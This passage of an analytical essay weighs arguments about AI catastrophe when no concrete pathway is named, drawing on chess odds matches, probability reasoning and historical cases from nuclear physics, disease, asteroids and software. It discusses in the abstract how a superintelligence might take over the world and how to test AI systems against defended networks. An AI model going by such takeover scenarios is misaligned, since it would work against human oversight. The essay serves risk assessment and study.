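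There is no agreed probability below which a danger stops mattering, because the threshold depends on how many people might die and what a precaution would cost. A one-in-a-million chance of a house fire can be ignored, but a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is at least as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. To illustrate how a limit could be calculated, Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of some project. If the project could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 6.5 million.

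Even Carlsmith's low-end figure of 1% is about 65,000 times that limit. The question of how small a risk people can ignore therefore arises mainly for critics who put the danger at one in a million or less. They would also have to explain why their argument for such a low number is so unlikely to be wrong.

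## Judging a scenario when nobody can name the means

The calculations so far mostly deal with pathways that somebody has described, but many people who fear a superintelligence expect it to use means that nobody has thought of yet. When a critic shows that one weapon is impossible and another would take decades, these people can answer that a machine much smarter than us will think of something else. Critics find this the most magical claim, because the people making it predict a result without explaining how the machine would achieve it.

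### What the word "intelligence" explains

The blogger Alexander Kruel made this complaint precise in *The Futility of Intelligence*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2012. He adapted Yudkowsky's essay criticising people who explain things by calling them "emergent", and turned it against Yudkowsky's own side.

Kruel tests a claim by deleting the word "intelligence" and checking whether anything is lost. For example, "an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology". We would expect the same events from either version. He also suggests replacing the word with "magic". The claim that an AI could use "superhuman magic" to acquire machinery over the internet seems as informative as the original.

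In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel compared the use of the word "intelligence" to a trick that the television writer Ron Moore described. The writers of *Star Trek* typed "tech" wherever a character needed to solve a problem, and consultants filled in the jargon later. Kruel mainly argued that nobody can estimate the probability or size of an AI's advantage from such a vague word.

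Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, had replied that "intelligent" explains things in the same way as "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out other explanations, such as a head start or rivals that weren't trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons.

Another reader found a claim that changes when the word "intelligence" is removed. The claim is that an AI will use its intelligence to take over the world by doing something nobody could foresee. Of the countless unforeseeable things an AI could do, very few would lead to taking over the world. It would have to find those few, and "intelligence" is our name for the ability to do that.

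So the word does have some meaning, but these replies don't answer Kruel's main point. We can know that a cheetah is fast without knowing whether it would beat a motorcycle. For that we need both speeds, and in most fields, though not in chess, nobody has measured intelligence in a way that allows such a comparison.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky had used chess to defend this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or even tell them from a lesser grandmaster's. But the weak player can predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss or a draw would prove the prediction wrong. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but can predict that they will arrive. The visitor only has to know that the friend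 wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

One reader didn't find this strange, because we do the same with a thermostat. If we set it to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is helpful because thermostats have obvious limits. If someone opens all the windows in January, a small heater may never get the room to 20°C. We trust the heater because we have seen it warm the room before, and the same reader pointed out that we trust Kasparov because of his past results.

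Chess players summarise past results in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 400-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, and an 800-point lead raises it to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The formula uses no information about the moves, so a prediction can be precise and reliable even if nobody can name the means.

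### Games without a record, and games with a ceiling

But Elo ratings come from many past games, and no superintelligence has played against humanity. A short record can also mislead. One of Kruel's readers imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and decides he is a genius, although one ordinary general in sixteen would do as well by luck. If only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every time, a general with four straight wins has about a 14% chance of being that good. After ten straight wins, the chance is about 91%.

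A record in one game is also only indirect evidence about performance in another. We can learn almost nothing from Kasparov's chess rating about how he would do as a general.

Some games also limit how much intelligence can help. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, so a superintelligence would do no better than a careful adult. Researchers have proved that draughts (checkers) also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, although perfect play is much harder to achieve. Kruel's reader noted that someone who could look up the right moves would never lose to a superintelligence.

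The reader suspected that much of life might be like this, with a limited stock of useful knowledge that very clever people soon exhaust. Alexander replied that a dog would make a terrible general, a chimpanzee a slightly better one and a five-year-old child a better one still, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop at human level. Kruel rejected the comparison and thought that luck and raw power decide most battles. None of them had evidence about minds far above ours. The point at which more intelligence stops helping probably differs from field to field, and a low limit in one field wouldn't protect people from an attack in another.

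### How far skill makes up for missing pieces

Chess also differs from a conflict with an AI in that both players start with the same pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the factories, laboratories and soldiers. Chess players can test how much such a lead is worth by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, has versions made for these games.

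In fast chess games, a much stronger player can win despite starting with fewer pieces. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of the chess program Leela that started each game without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, reports that Nakamura lost the next match 9½–4½, even though Leela played without a rook, which is more valuable than a knight.

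Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost, 20 to 14.

The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman gave Leela's results from one-minute games it played without a queen against very highly rated players. Leela had won 338, drawn 50 and lost 58. That is a score of 81%, which corresponds to a lead of about 256 points.

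People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had an hour for each game, beat the chess engine Leela, which played without a knight, with two wins, one loss and five draws. A day later Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, played Leela at the same handicap with only three minutes a game and two extra seconds a move, and lost 8½ to ½.

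Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which strong club players and masters started with an extra rook and had 90 minutes each. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman estimated that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. He is not a neutral judge, but the players were playing for prize money, and an independent program checked their moves. No player beat Leela with less than 97% accuracy.

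Great skill at ordinary chess wasn't enough to overcome the handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version, which used a regular Leela network, with six wins, two losses and two draws. Later that year the developers trained a network specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it won 14 of 18 games against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, and lost two.

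The odds versions succeed partly by playing for human mistakes. They avoid exchanging pieces, and *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that they often choose moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a person probably won't. Developers can refine this style over a huge number of games (the odds versions had played more than a million by December 2025), but a superintelligence couldn't rehearse a whole takeover of the world that way.

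The matches show that the side with more resources doesn't always win. They also support the critic who says that skill has limits, since even a perfect player can't checkmate anyone with a king alone. Nobody knows whether humanity's lead over an AI system would be more like an extra knight or an extra army. The rules of chess also prevent people from adding new pieces or unplugging the computer, and the computer from starting the game secretly.

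### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

A critic may accept all of this and still want to see one convincing pathway. Nielsen gives three reasons why such a pathway is hard to provide, which he calls persuasion paradoxes. One, mentioned above, is that publishing a complete recipe would create the danger.

A strong enough warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. Nielsen gives the example of climate change, where fear of the consequences has helped drive investment in renewable energy. If the worst never happens, people may conclude that the warning was wrong.

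Any pathway a person can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so no human example can fully show what a superintelligence would add. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had the same trouble writing characters smarter than himself, and called it "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen thinks we can still predict a little about what a superintelligence could do, because we know it would have to obey the laws of physics.

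This last paradox applies only to complete descriptions. People can often say what a step would achieve without knowing how to do it. For example, we can work out what would happen if someone found a fast way to break the codes that protect bank transfers, even though nobody knows one. A scenario with one such gap is much easier to judge than "it will think of something", because experts can examine the rest of the plan and estimate how hard it would be to fill the gap.

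Nielsen admits that a lack of concrete scenarios normally counts against a risk, as it would for meteor strikes or natural pandemics. He thinks it counts for little here, because people have a good reason to withhold the details. But he also says the paradoxes hold even if the worries are "total baloney". Researchers could partly solve the problem by showing the details in private to a few experts, including sceptics, who could then publish only their verdict.

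### Questions for an oracle

Nielsen gets around the problem by leaving AI out at first. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, follow a simple recipe to build a device that destroys the world. If the oracle says yes, a recipe for ruin exists. In one variant, he asks for the lowest cost at which this is possible. In another, he asks whether some easily made, low-energy arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world.

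Even experts disagree about some questions of this kind. When Nielsen asked on Twitter what would happen if someone fired a single electron at the Earth with an almost unimaginable energy, people who knew the relevant physics gave conflicting answers.

Nielsen has found that quite a few scientists with broad knowledge of technology think a recipe for ruin is plausible, though many people can't believe one is possible. These scientists know how unlikely many real discoveries would have sounded beforehand. Nielsen asks us to imagine describing fire to someone who has never seen it, as a substance that feeds itself, moves very fast and can destroy an area the size of a country. If the air contained much more oxygen, fire might have been close to a recipe for ruin.

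There is an argument that at least one recipe, Vonnegut's ice-nine, can't exist. Water molecules in the oceans have been colliding in all sorts of arrangements for billions of years, so if a seed of ice-nine were possible, one would have formed by now and frozen the seas. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because a designer could make something that chance never would. If a seed needed 300 independent either-or choices to come out right, there would be about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the right one could easily never have occurred in the oceans. So the argument is good evidence against simple recipes but weak evidence against complicated ones.

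Only after asking whether a recipe exists does Nielsen ask whether a superintelligence could find it. The chance that it finds one is the product of two probabilities:

P(a recipe is found) = P(a recipe exists) × P(it is found, given that it exists)

With invented numbers, a 20% chance that a recipe exists and a 30% chance of finding it if it does would give a total of 6%. Separating the two questions helps people see what they disagree about. Two critics may both put the total at 1%, one because she thinks no such recipes exist and the other because he thinks they are too hard to find. A discovery about matter or disease might change the first critic's mind, while the second would be more interested in how fast AI systems are improving at science. Whether a recipe exists doesn't depend on a superintelligence, and neither does Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology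 would devastate civilisation by default.

But dividing the question this way doesn't give us either number. To answer the first question, someone would have to find a recipe or prove that none exists, and nobody knows how to begin such a proof. Recipes are also only one type of pathway, as Nielsen says. An AI system that slowly gained control of armies and power stations wouldn't need a recipe simple enough for a teenager to follow.

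### Causes missing from the list

Without an oracle, people have to guess how much is missing from the list of known pathways, and there is evidence that they guess too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied such guesses with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had seven main branches, covering the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

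The researchers asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car that won't start and to say how many belonged on each branch of the tree. A second group of mechanics did the same with three of the main branches removed. The missing causes were still just as common, so the second group should have put all of those cases under "all other problems". If the three branches would have accounted for 40 cases, "all other problems" should have grown by 40.

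It grew too little, because people assigned many of the missing cases to the branches they could still see. *Fault Trees*, the paper that reports the experiment, describes people as "quite insensitive to what had been left out". This was true of both college students and mechanics.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested several explanations, including that people don't think of causes that aren't listed. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

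Someone who has just watched a critic refute five famous AI scenarios may make the same mistake and give too little weight to everything else. Support theory describes a closely related effect, in which a longer list makes an event seem more likely. But Fischhoff and colleagues knew that the missing causes were real, because they had removed them. Nobody knows whether the list of AI scenarios is missing any workable pathways. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust a low gut estimate for unnamed pathways, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

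### What evidence bears on an unnamed pathway?

The critic's best answer is that nobody can test an unnamed pathway. Even if critics refuted every scenario on the list, a believer could still say that the machine will think of something else, so no refutation would count against the belief. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a black box that can produce any amount of novelty. A critic could equally say that people defending themselves with their own AI systems might think of something.

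The critic is right that we can't test a particular pathway without knowing what it is, but we can still gather evidence about whether such pathways are common. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, because it has records of past fires, but we have no equivalent records for AI.

Researchers could start building one by writing down their expectations in advance, as one of Kruel's readers suggested. For example, security experts could list every way they can think of to break into a well-defended test network, and block them all. If an AI system then got in by a route that wasn't on the list, and other systems did the same in quite different fields, we should take unnamed pathways more seriously. We should take them less seriously if the systems succeeded only by the listed routes, or failed once the experts had blocked those. AISI's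 simulated attacks can't settle this, because those networks had no defenders.

The tasks should also be unfamiliar to the AI system. Navara's win suggests that even superhuman skill at a game may not carry over well to a changed version of it until the system has trained for that version. Success at the first attempt on many unfamiliar tasks would be much stronger evidence for unnamed pathways than success after thousands of attempts at each. If much more capable systems did no better than their predecessors in the fields that matter most for an attack, that would suggest a ceiling and count against unnamed pathways.

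Failed searches should lower belief as well, but the amount depends on how thorough they were. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a recipe for ruin exists. If a search with a 50% chance of finding an existing recipe finds nothing, our estimate falls to about 11%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding it, our estimate falls to about 19%. The failure to find a recipe so far is therefore weak evidence, because few people have looked and they have covered only a tiny part of what is possible. A thorough search by capable AI systems would tell us much more, but finding a recipe would itself create the danger.

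## Checking the argument against nuclear physics, disease, asteroids and software

Scientists argued for about forty years over whether anyone could release the energy inside atoms. Some confidently predicted it without knowing how it would happen, and critics showed that the proposed methods would fail, much as critics of AI catastrophe do with pathways today. The argument ended when scientists found a method that worked. People also dismissed certain dangers from microbes, asteroids and software, and we know what happened in those cases too. These cases help show which reasons for dismissal are reliable, and whether a rare exception can decide the outcome.

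### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the most famous dismissal of atomic energy at a scientific meeting in September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was "talking moonshine". The London Times report, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), left out both conditions and applied the phrase to anyone "who looked for a source of power in the transformation of the atoms". The remark was true in 1933, but only with those conditions.

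Rutherford had good grounds. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used a machine in his laboratory to fire protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who built similar machines in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but nobody has produced useful power that way.

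Rutherford also saw where his argument might fail. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and in a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce plenty of them using little energy. A uranium chain reaction does that. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, thinks Rutherford deliberately talked down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that wild speculation irritated him.

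Other sceptics had weaker grounds. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was convinced that the creator had put "some fool-proof elements into his handiwork". He also argued that only the heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these make up less than one per cent of all matter. But one per cent of the Earth's crust is a huge amount of material, and Millikan had ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei.

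Those who believed atomic energy could be harnessed didn't know how to do it either. The chemist Francis Aston calculated in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back, but he had no way to do this. Arno Brasch, a physicist in Berlin, tried to power his experiments with lightning on a Swiss mountain. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that neutrons might break a uranium nucleus into several large pieces. Published measurements already implied that this would release energy, but other scientists largely ignored her, and nobody seems to have proposed it as a source of power. A critic in 1935 could have refuted every proposed method and still been wrong to dismiss atomic energy. This is the best historical support for taking unnamed pathways seriously.

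### The uranium that mattered

Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power. Szilard's first idea for a chain reaction used charged particles, which Rutherford knew rarely hit a nucleus. Szilard later told a friend, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office."

Szilard then thought of neutrons. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. Neither he nor the Russian physicist Lev Landau, who had the same idea, knew of an element that would do this. Szilard filed patents anyway. He hoped that beryllium, and later indium, would work, but neither did. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it.

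That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. In January Szilard cabled London that the Admiralty should disregard his letter.

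Able physicists still had doubts. Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, then saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. Frisch at first thought a chain reaction couldn't happen, because uranium deposits exist and haven't blown up. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page from the campaign for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how Enrico Fermi answered the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" and then put the chance at 10%. Isidor Rabi, who had agreed with Rutherford in 1933, told Fermi that 10% was not a remote possibility if they might die of it.

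Experiments in Paris and New York that spring found that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons (the correct figure is about 2.5). If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and 80 doublings are enough to split nearly a kilogram of uranium.

But most uranium won't sustain such an explosion. In February 1939 Niels Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and experiments confirmed this a year later. An expert could have said truthfully that more than 99% of uranium atoms were no use for the Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium-235 that Americans had separated out in huge factories. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium made from the common form of uranium, but the reactors that made it ran on the fission of uranium-235, so both bombs depended on the rare form.

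Before Frisch made his mistake about uranium deposits, Rutherford had made a similar one. He once assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Both men relied on a natural experiment, a case where the relevant conditions have already occurred in nature and we can see the result. But ordinary uranium ore lacks those conditions, because it contains too little uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction and its impurities absorb neutrons.

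Rutherford and Frisch were also wrong about the result. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a chain reaction had run without an explosion in a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 made up more than 3% of natural uranium.

The two atomic bombs dropped in 1945 killed far fewer people than a catastrophe would. Nielsen dates the great powers' ability to threaten humanity's existence to about 1960. Fission made that threat possible, but creating it took years of deliberate effort and, Nielsen notes, a sizeable share of the world's resources.

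### An expert in explosives

William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, had much weaker grounds for his doubts than Rutherford did. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his prediction that the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives".

Nielsen defends Leahy against the charge that he lacked imagination. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and the Hiroshima bomb does sound absurd to someone who has never heard of nuclear weapons, since it worked by bringing together two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry. Leahy later blamed his error on his long experience with naval explosives, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. Those explosives are chemical, and a single fission releases tens of millions of times more energy than a single chemical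 reaction in them. He had cited only experience with weapons that work differently, and no law, calculation or experiment against the bomb.

### A hydrogen bomb nearly three times too strong

By 1954 American scientists understood hydrogen bombs well enough to build them, but they badly underestimated the yield of the one they tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March that year. It yielded 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the designers expected 5 to 6, while *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7.

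The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected one of them, lithium-7, to be inert. Nielsen explains that it turned into tritium far faster than they had expected. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a different reaction, in which lithium-7 releases two neutrons and becomes lithium-6. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact explanation was still classified.

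Castle Bravo shows that a surprise can be deadly, but its cause was not a rare exception. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers' model left out an important reaction in the rest, which they had assumed was inert. Because of the same assumption, they underestimated a later test, Castle Romeo, which produced 11 megatons, about three times the prediction. Another bomb in the series fizzled, so the designers' errors weren't all in the dangerous direction.

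The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a disaster, but far too small to count as a catastrophe. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. American authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders only after radioactive debris had fallen on their islands. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

### Rare microbes and rare software flaws

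Nearly all microbes are harmless to people, but the few exceptions have been enough to cause catastrophes. Biologists have counted about 1,400 species that cause disease in people, out of at least a million microbial species and possibly far more, and only a handful have caused great pandemics. One bacterium caused the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and an influenza virus killed perhaps 50 million people from 1918 to 1920.

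A single dangerous microbe can do so much harm because it copies itself. Some AI pathways would also involve self-copying, such as a program that spreads from computer to computer. A pathway without self-copying has to produce all of its harm directly, so finding one that works doesn't guarantee a large effect.

Researchers can also create a dangerous exception by accident. Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile altered the mousepox virus, and it killed mice that would normally have survived, including some they had vaccinated. Nielsen dates this to 2004, but the scientists published it in 2001. He adds that later work made the virus even deadlier to vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. A small change to a familiar virus can therefore have a result its makers didn't expect, though a similar change might not work in a human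 disease.

Software flaws differ just as widely in the harm they do. By the end of 2025, companies and researchers had published about 300,000 flaws, and the American government's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited listed about 1,500, or 0.5%. The catalogue is incomplete, and some estimates of the share exploited are closer to 6%, but attackers seem to ignore the great majority.

One rare flaw can still do a lot of damage. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used a flaw in Windows to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On the first day of the attack, a security researcher found a way to stop the program. The damage was far short of a catastrophe.

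The low share of exploited flaws also doesn't mean that the others are unusable. Attackers leave many of them alone because exploiting them would take too much work or because there is an easier way in. Attack methods that take less work could raise the share.

### Why the atmosphere didn't catch fire

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set off an unstoppable chain reaction in the air. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Emil Konopinski showed that this couldn't happen. Hours before the first test, in July 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

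Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. For the air to burn, nitrogen nuclei would have to fuse and release enough energy to make more nitrogen fuse. But very hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the physicists compared the gain with the loss at each temperature. They didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air. They identified a further energy loss that would increase the margin.

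This explains why the nitrogen calculation was more trustworthy than the one for Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing, so any error in that assumption could only mean a bigger explosion than predicted. For nitrogen, the physicists replaced an unknown number with a deliberately pessimistic one, so if that number was wrong, the real danger was probably smaller than calculated.

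However, they didn't claim certainty. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and that they recommended further work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. The paper questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. That criticism is right, because a margin of 1.6 shows how large an error in the inputs would have to be to undermine the argument, but doesn't show how likely such an error is. Turning a margin into a probability requires estimating the chance that the argument is flawed, as in the formula by Ord and colleagues.

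### Black holes, cosmic rays and polywater

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* asks whether the theoretical case for the collider's safety could be as flawed as the work behind Castle Bravo. The question was fair because nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate, although standard physics implied that the collider couldn't make black holes and that any it did make would evaporate at once.

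Physicists therefore added a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than the collider's particles. Over its history, the Earth has survived as many high-energy collisions from cosmic rays as at least a hundred thousand such colliders would produce in their working lives.

The argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes too. Astronomers can see many that have survived for a very long time. These stars also avoid another problem with using the Earth as evidence, since nobody would be here to notice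 if a black hole had destroyed it.

The safety case was strong because it didn't depend on a single argument. Even if black holes don't evaporate, the survival of old stars is still evidence that the collisions are safe. Its natural experiment was also much better than Rutherford's, because physicists had looked for differences between natural collisions and those in the collider and had accounted for them.

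Polywater shows another way for a danger to disappear. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported a syrupy form of water that formed in very thin quartz tubes and froze only at low temperatures. In 1969, F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that if it escaped, it might turn ordinary water into polywater, much like Vonnegut's ice-nine.

A natural experiment was reassuring here too. Quartz and water have been in contact all over the Earth for billions of years, so if polywater formed that easily and spread, the oceans would have changed long ago. The argument is stronger here than for ice-nine because polywater supposedly formed by itself in a common mineral. Within a few years, chemists showed that polywater was just ordinary water with impurities, so there was no rare exception to worry about. One of them, Denis Rousseau, found that its infrared spectrum closely matched that of sweat.

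### The population bomb

People who dismissed the "population bomb" were also right about the outcome, but they had no evidence as strong as a calculated margin or a natural experiment. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. Famines did occur, but none on that scale.

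Nielsen, who grew up with this fear, credits urbanisation, birth control, and better food production and distribution with removing most of the danger. India's wheat harvest, for example, rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Farmers, plant breeders and governments made this happen, some of them in response to the warnings, and their success was not guaranteed.

Nielsen says pessimists easily confuse not knowing of a solution with there being no solution. Critics of the argument for AI catastrophe can make the same mistake in reverse when they treat the lack of a known workable pathway as proof that none exists.

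### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

Astronomers are unusual in measuring the danger that remains. In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres wide. By the end of January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%, and on 18 February NASA put it at 3.1%. Within a week the estimate had fallen to a few thousandths of 1%, and astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth.

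The chance rose before it disappeared, which often happens as measurements improve. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.2 million km long at a random point. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it sits on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. As more observations shorten the line further, the Earth eventually falls outside it, unless the asteroid is going to hit.

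A 3% estimate that later falls to zero therefore isn't a mistake. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms. A critic who dismissed all 100 would be right about 97 times, but wrong about the three asteroids that hit. Even those impacts would be local disasters, because an asteroid of this size could devastate a city but not a continent.

Astronomers also estimate how many asteroids they haven't found, for example by checking how often a new search finds ones they had already catalogued. They have catalogued more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of these will hit the Earth in the next century.

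This method works for other lists too. Suppose one team lists 40 ways to break into a network and a second team, working separately, lists 50. If 20 appear on both lists, the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the ways in, the total is about 100. Together the teams have listed 70, so about 30 are missing.

Experts could try this with AI pathways, which would be better than guessing how much their lists leave out. But the method gives too low a total if both teams tend to miss the same things. For example, telescopes on the ground can't observe objects coming from the direction of the Sun. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide approached from that direction undetected and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people. People who list AI pathways probably share blind spots too, because they have read many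 of the same books and papers.

### Remembered errors are a biased sample

People retell the stories of Rutherford and Leahy because both men were wrong, and they have little reason to retell a correct dismissal. The two cases therefore don't show that experts are usually wrong when they call something impossible.

The French Academy of Sciences has made both correct and mistaken dismissals. In 1775 it announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Later physics and mathematics proved it right about both. A few years earlier, a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier had told the academy that a stone villagers said had fallen from the sky was an ordinary rock. It was a meteorite, and writers on scientific blunders still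 tell the story.

People who judge experts by the cases they remember can greatly overestimate how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts make 1,000 claims that something is impossible, and 50 turn out to be wrong. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only 1% of the correct ones, they will remember 25 errors and about 10 successes. They will think experts are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

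Critics of the argument for AI catastrophe also have a biased sample. They remember the population bomb and other false alarms, and may forget warnings that people were harmed by ignoring, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. No sample can include a mistaken dismissal that led to human extinction, because nobody would be left to remember it.

A systematic count of the times experts have called something impossible would help, but nobody seems to have made one. In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke supported this rule with hand-picked stories, which have the same selection bias.

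The history by Badash and colleagues is less selective because it collects statements from both sides over several decades, but it covers only one question. Experts were divided even over Rutherford's famously mistaken 1933 remark. When the Associated Press reported scientists' reactions to it, three agreed with him and two didn't.

A proper count would have to include claims regardless of how they turned out, for instance every such claim in one journal over ten years, and should record the grounds for each. The cases here suggest that claims based on a well-tested law or a pessimistic calculation would prove correct much more often than claims based on the lack of a known method, but we can't estimate the difference from a dozen famous cases.

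### How far the comparison with AI holds

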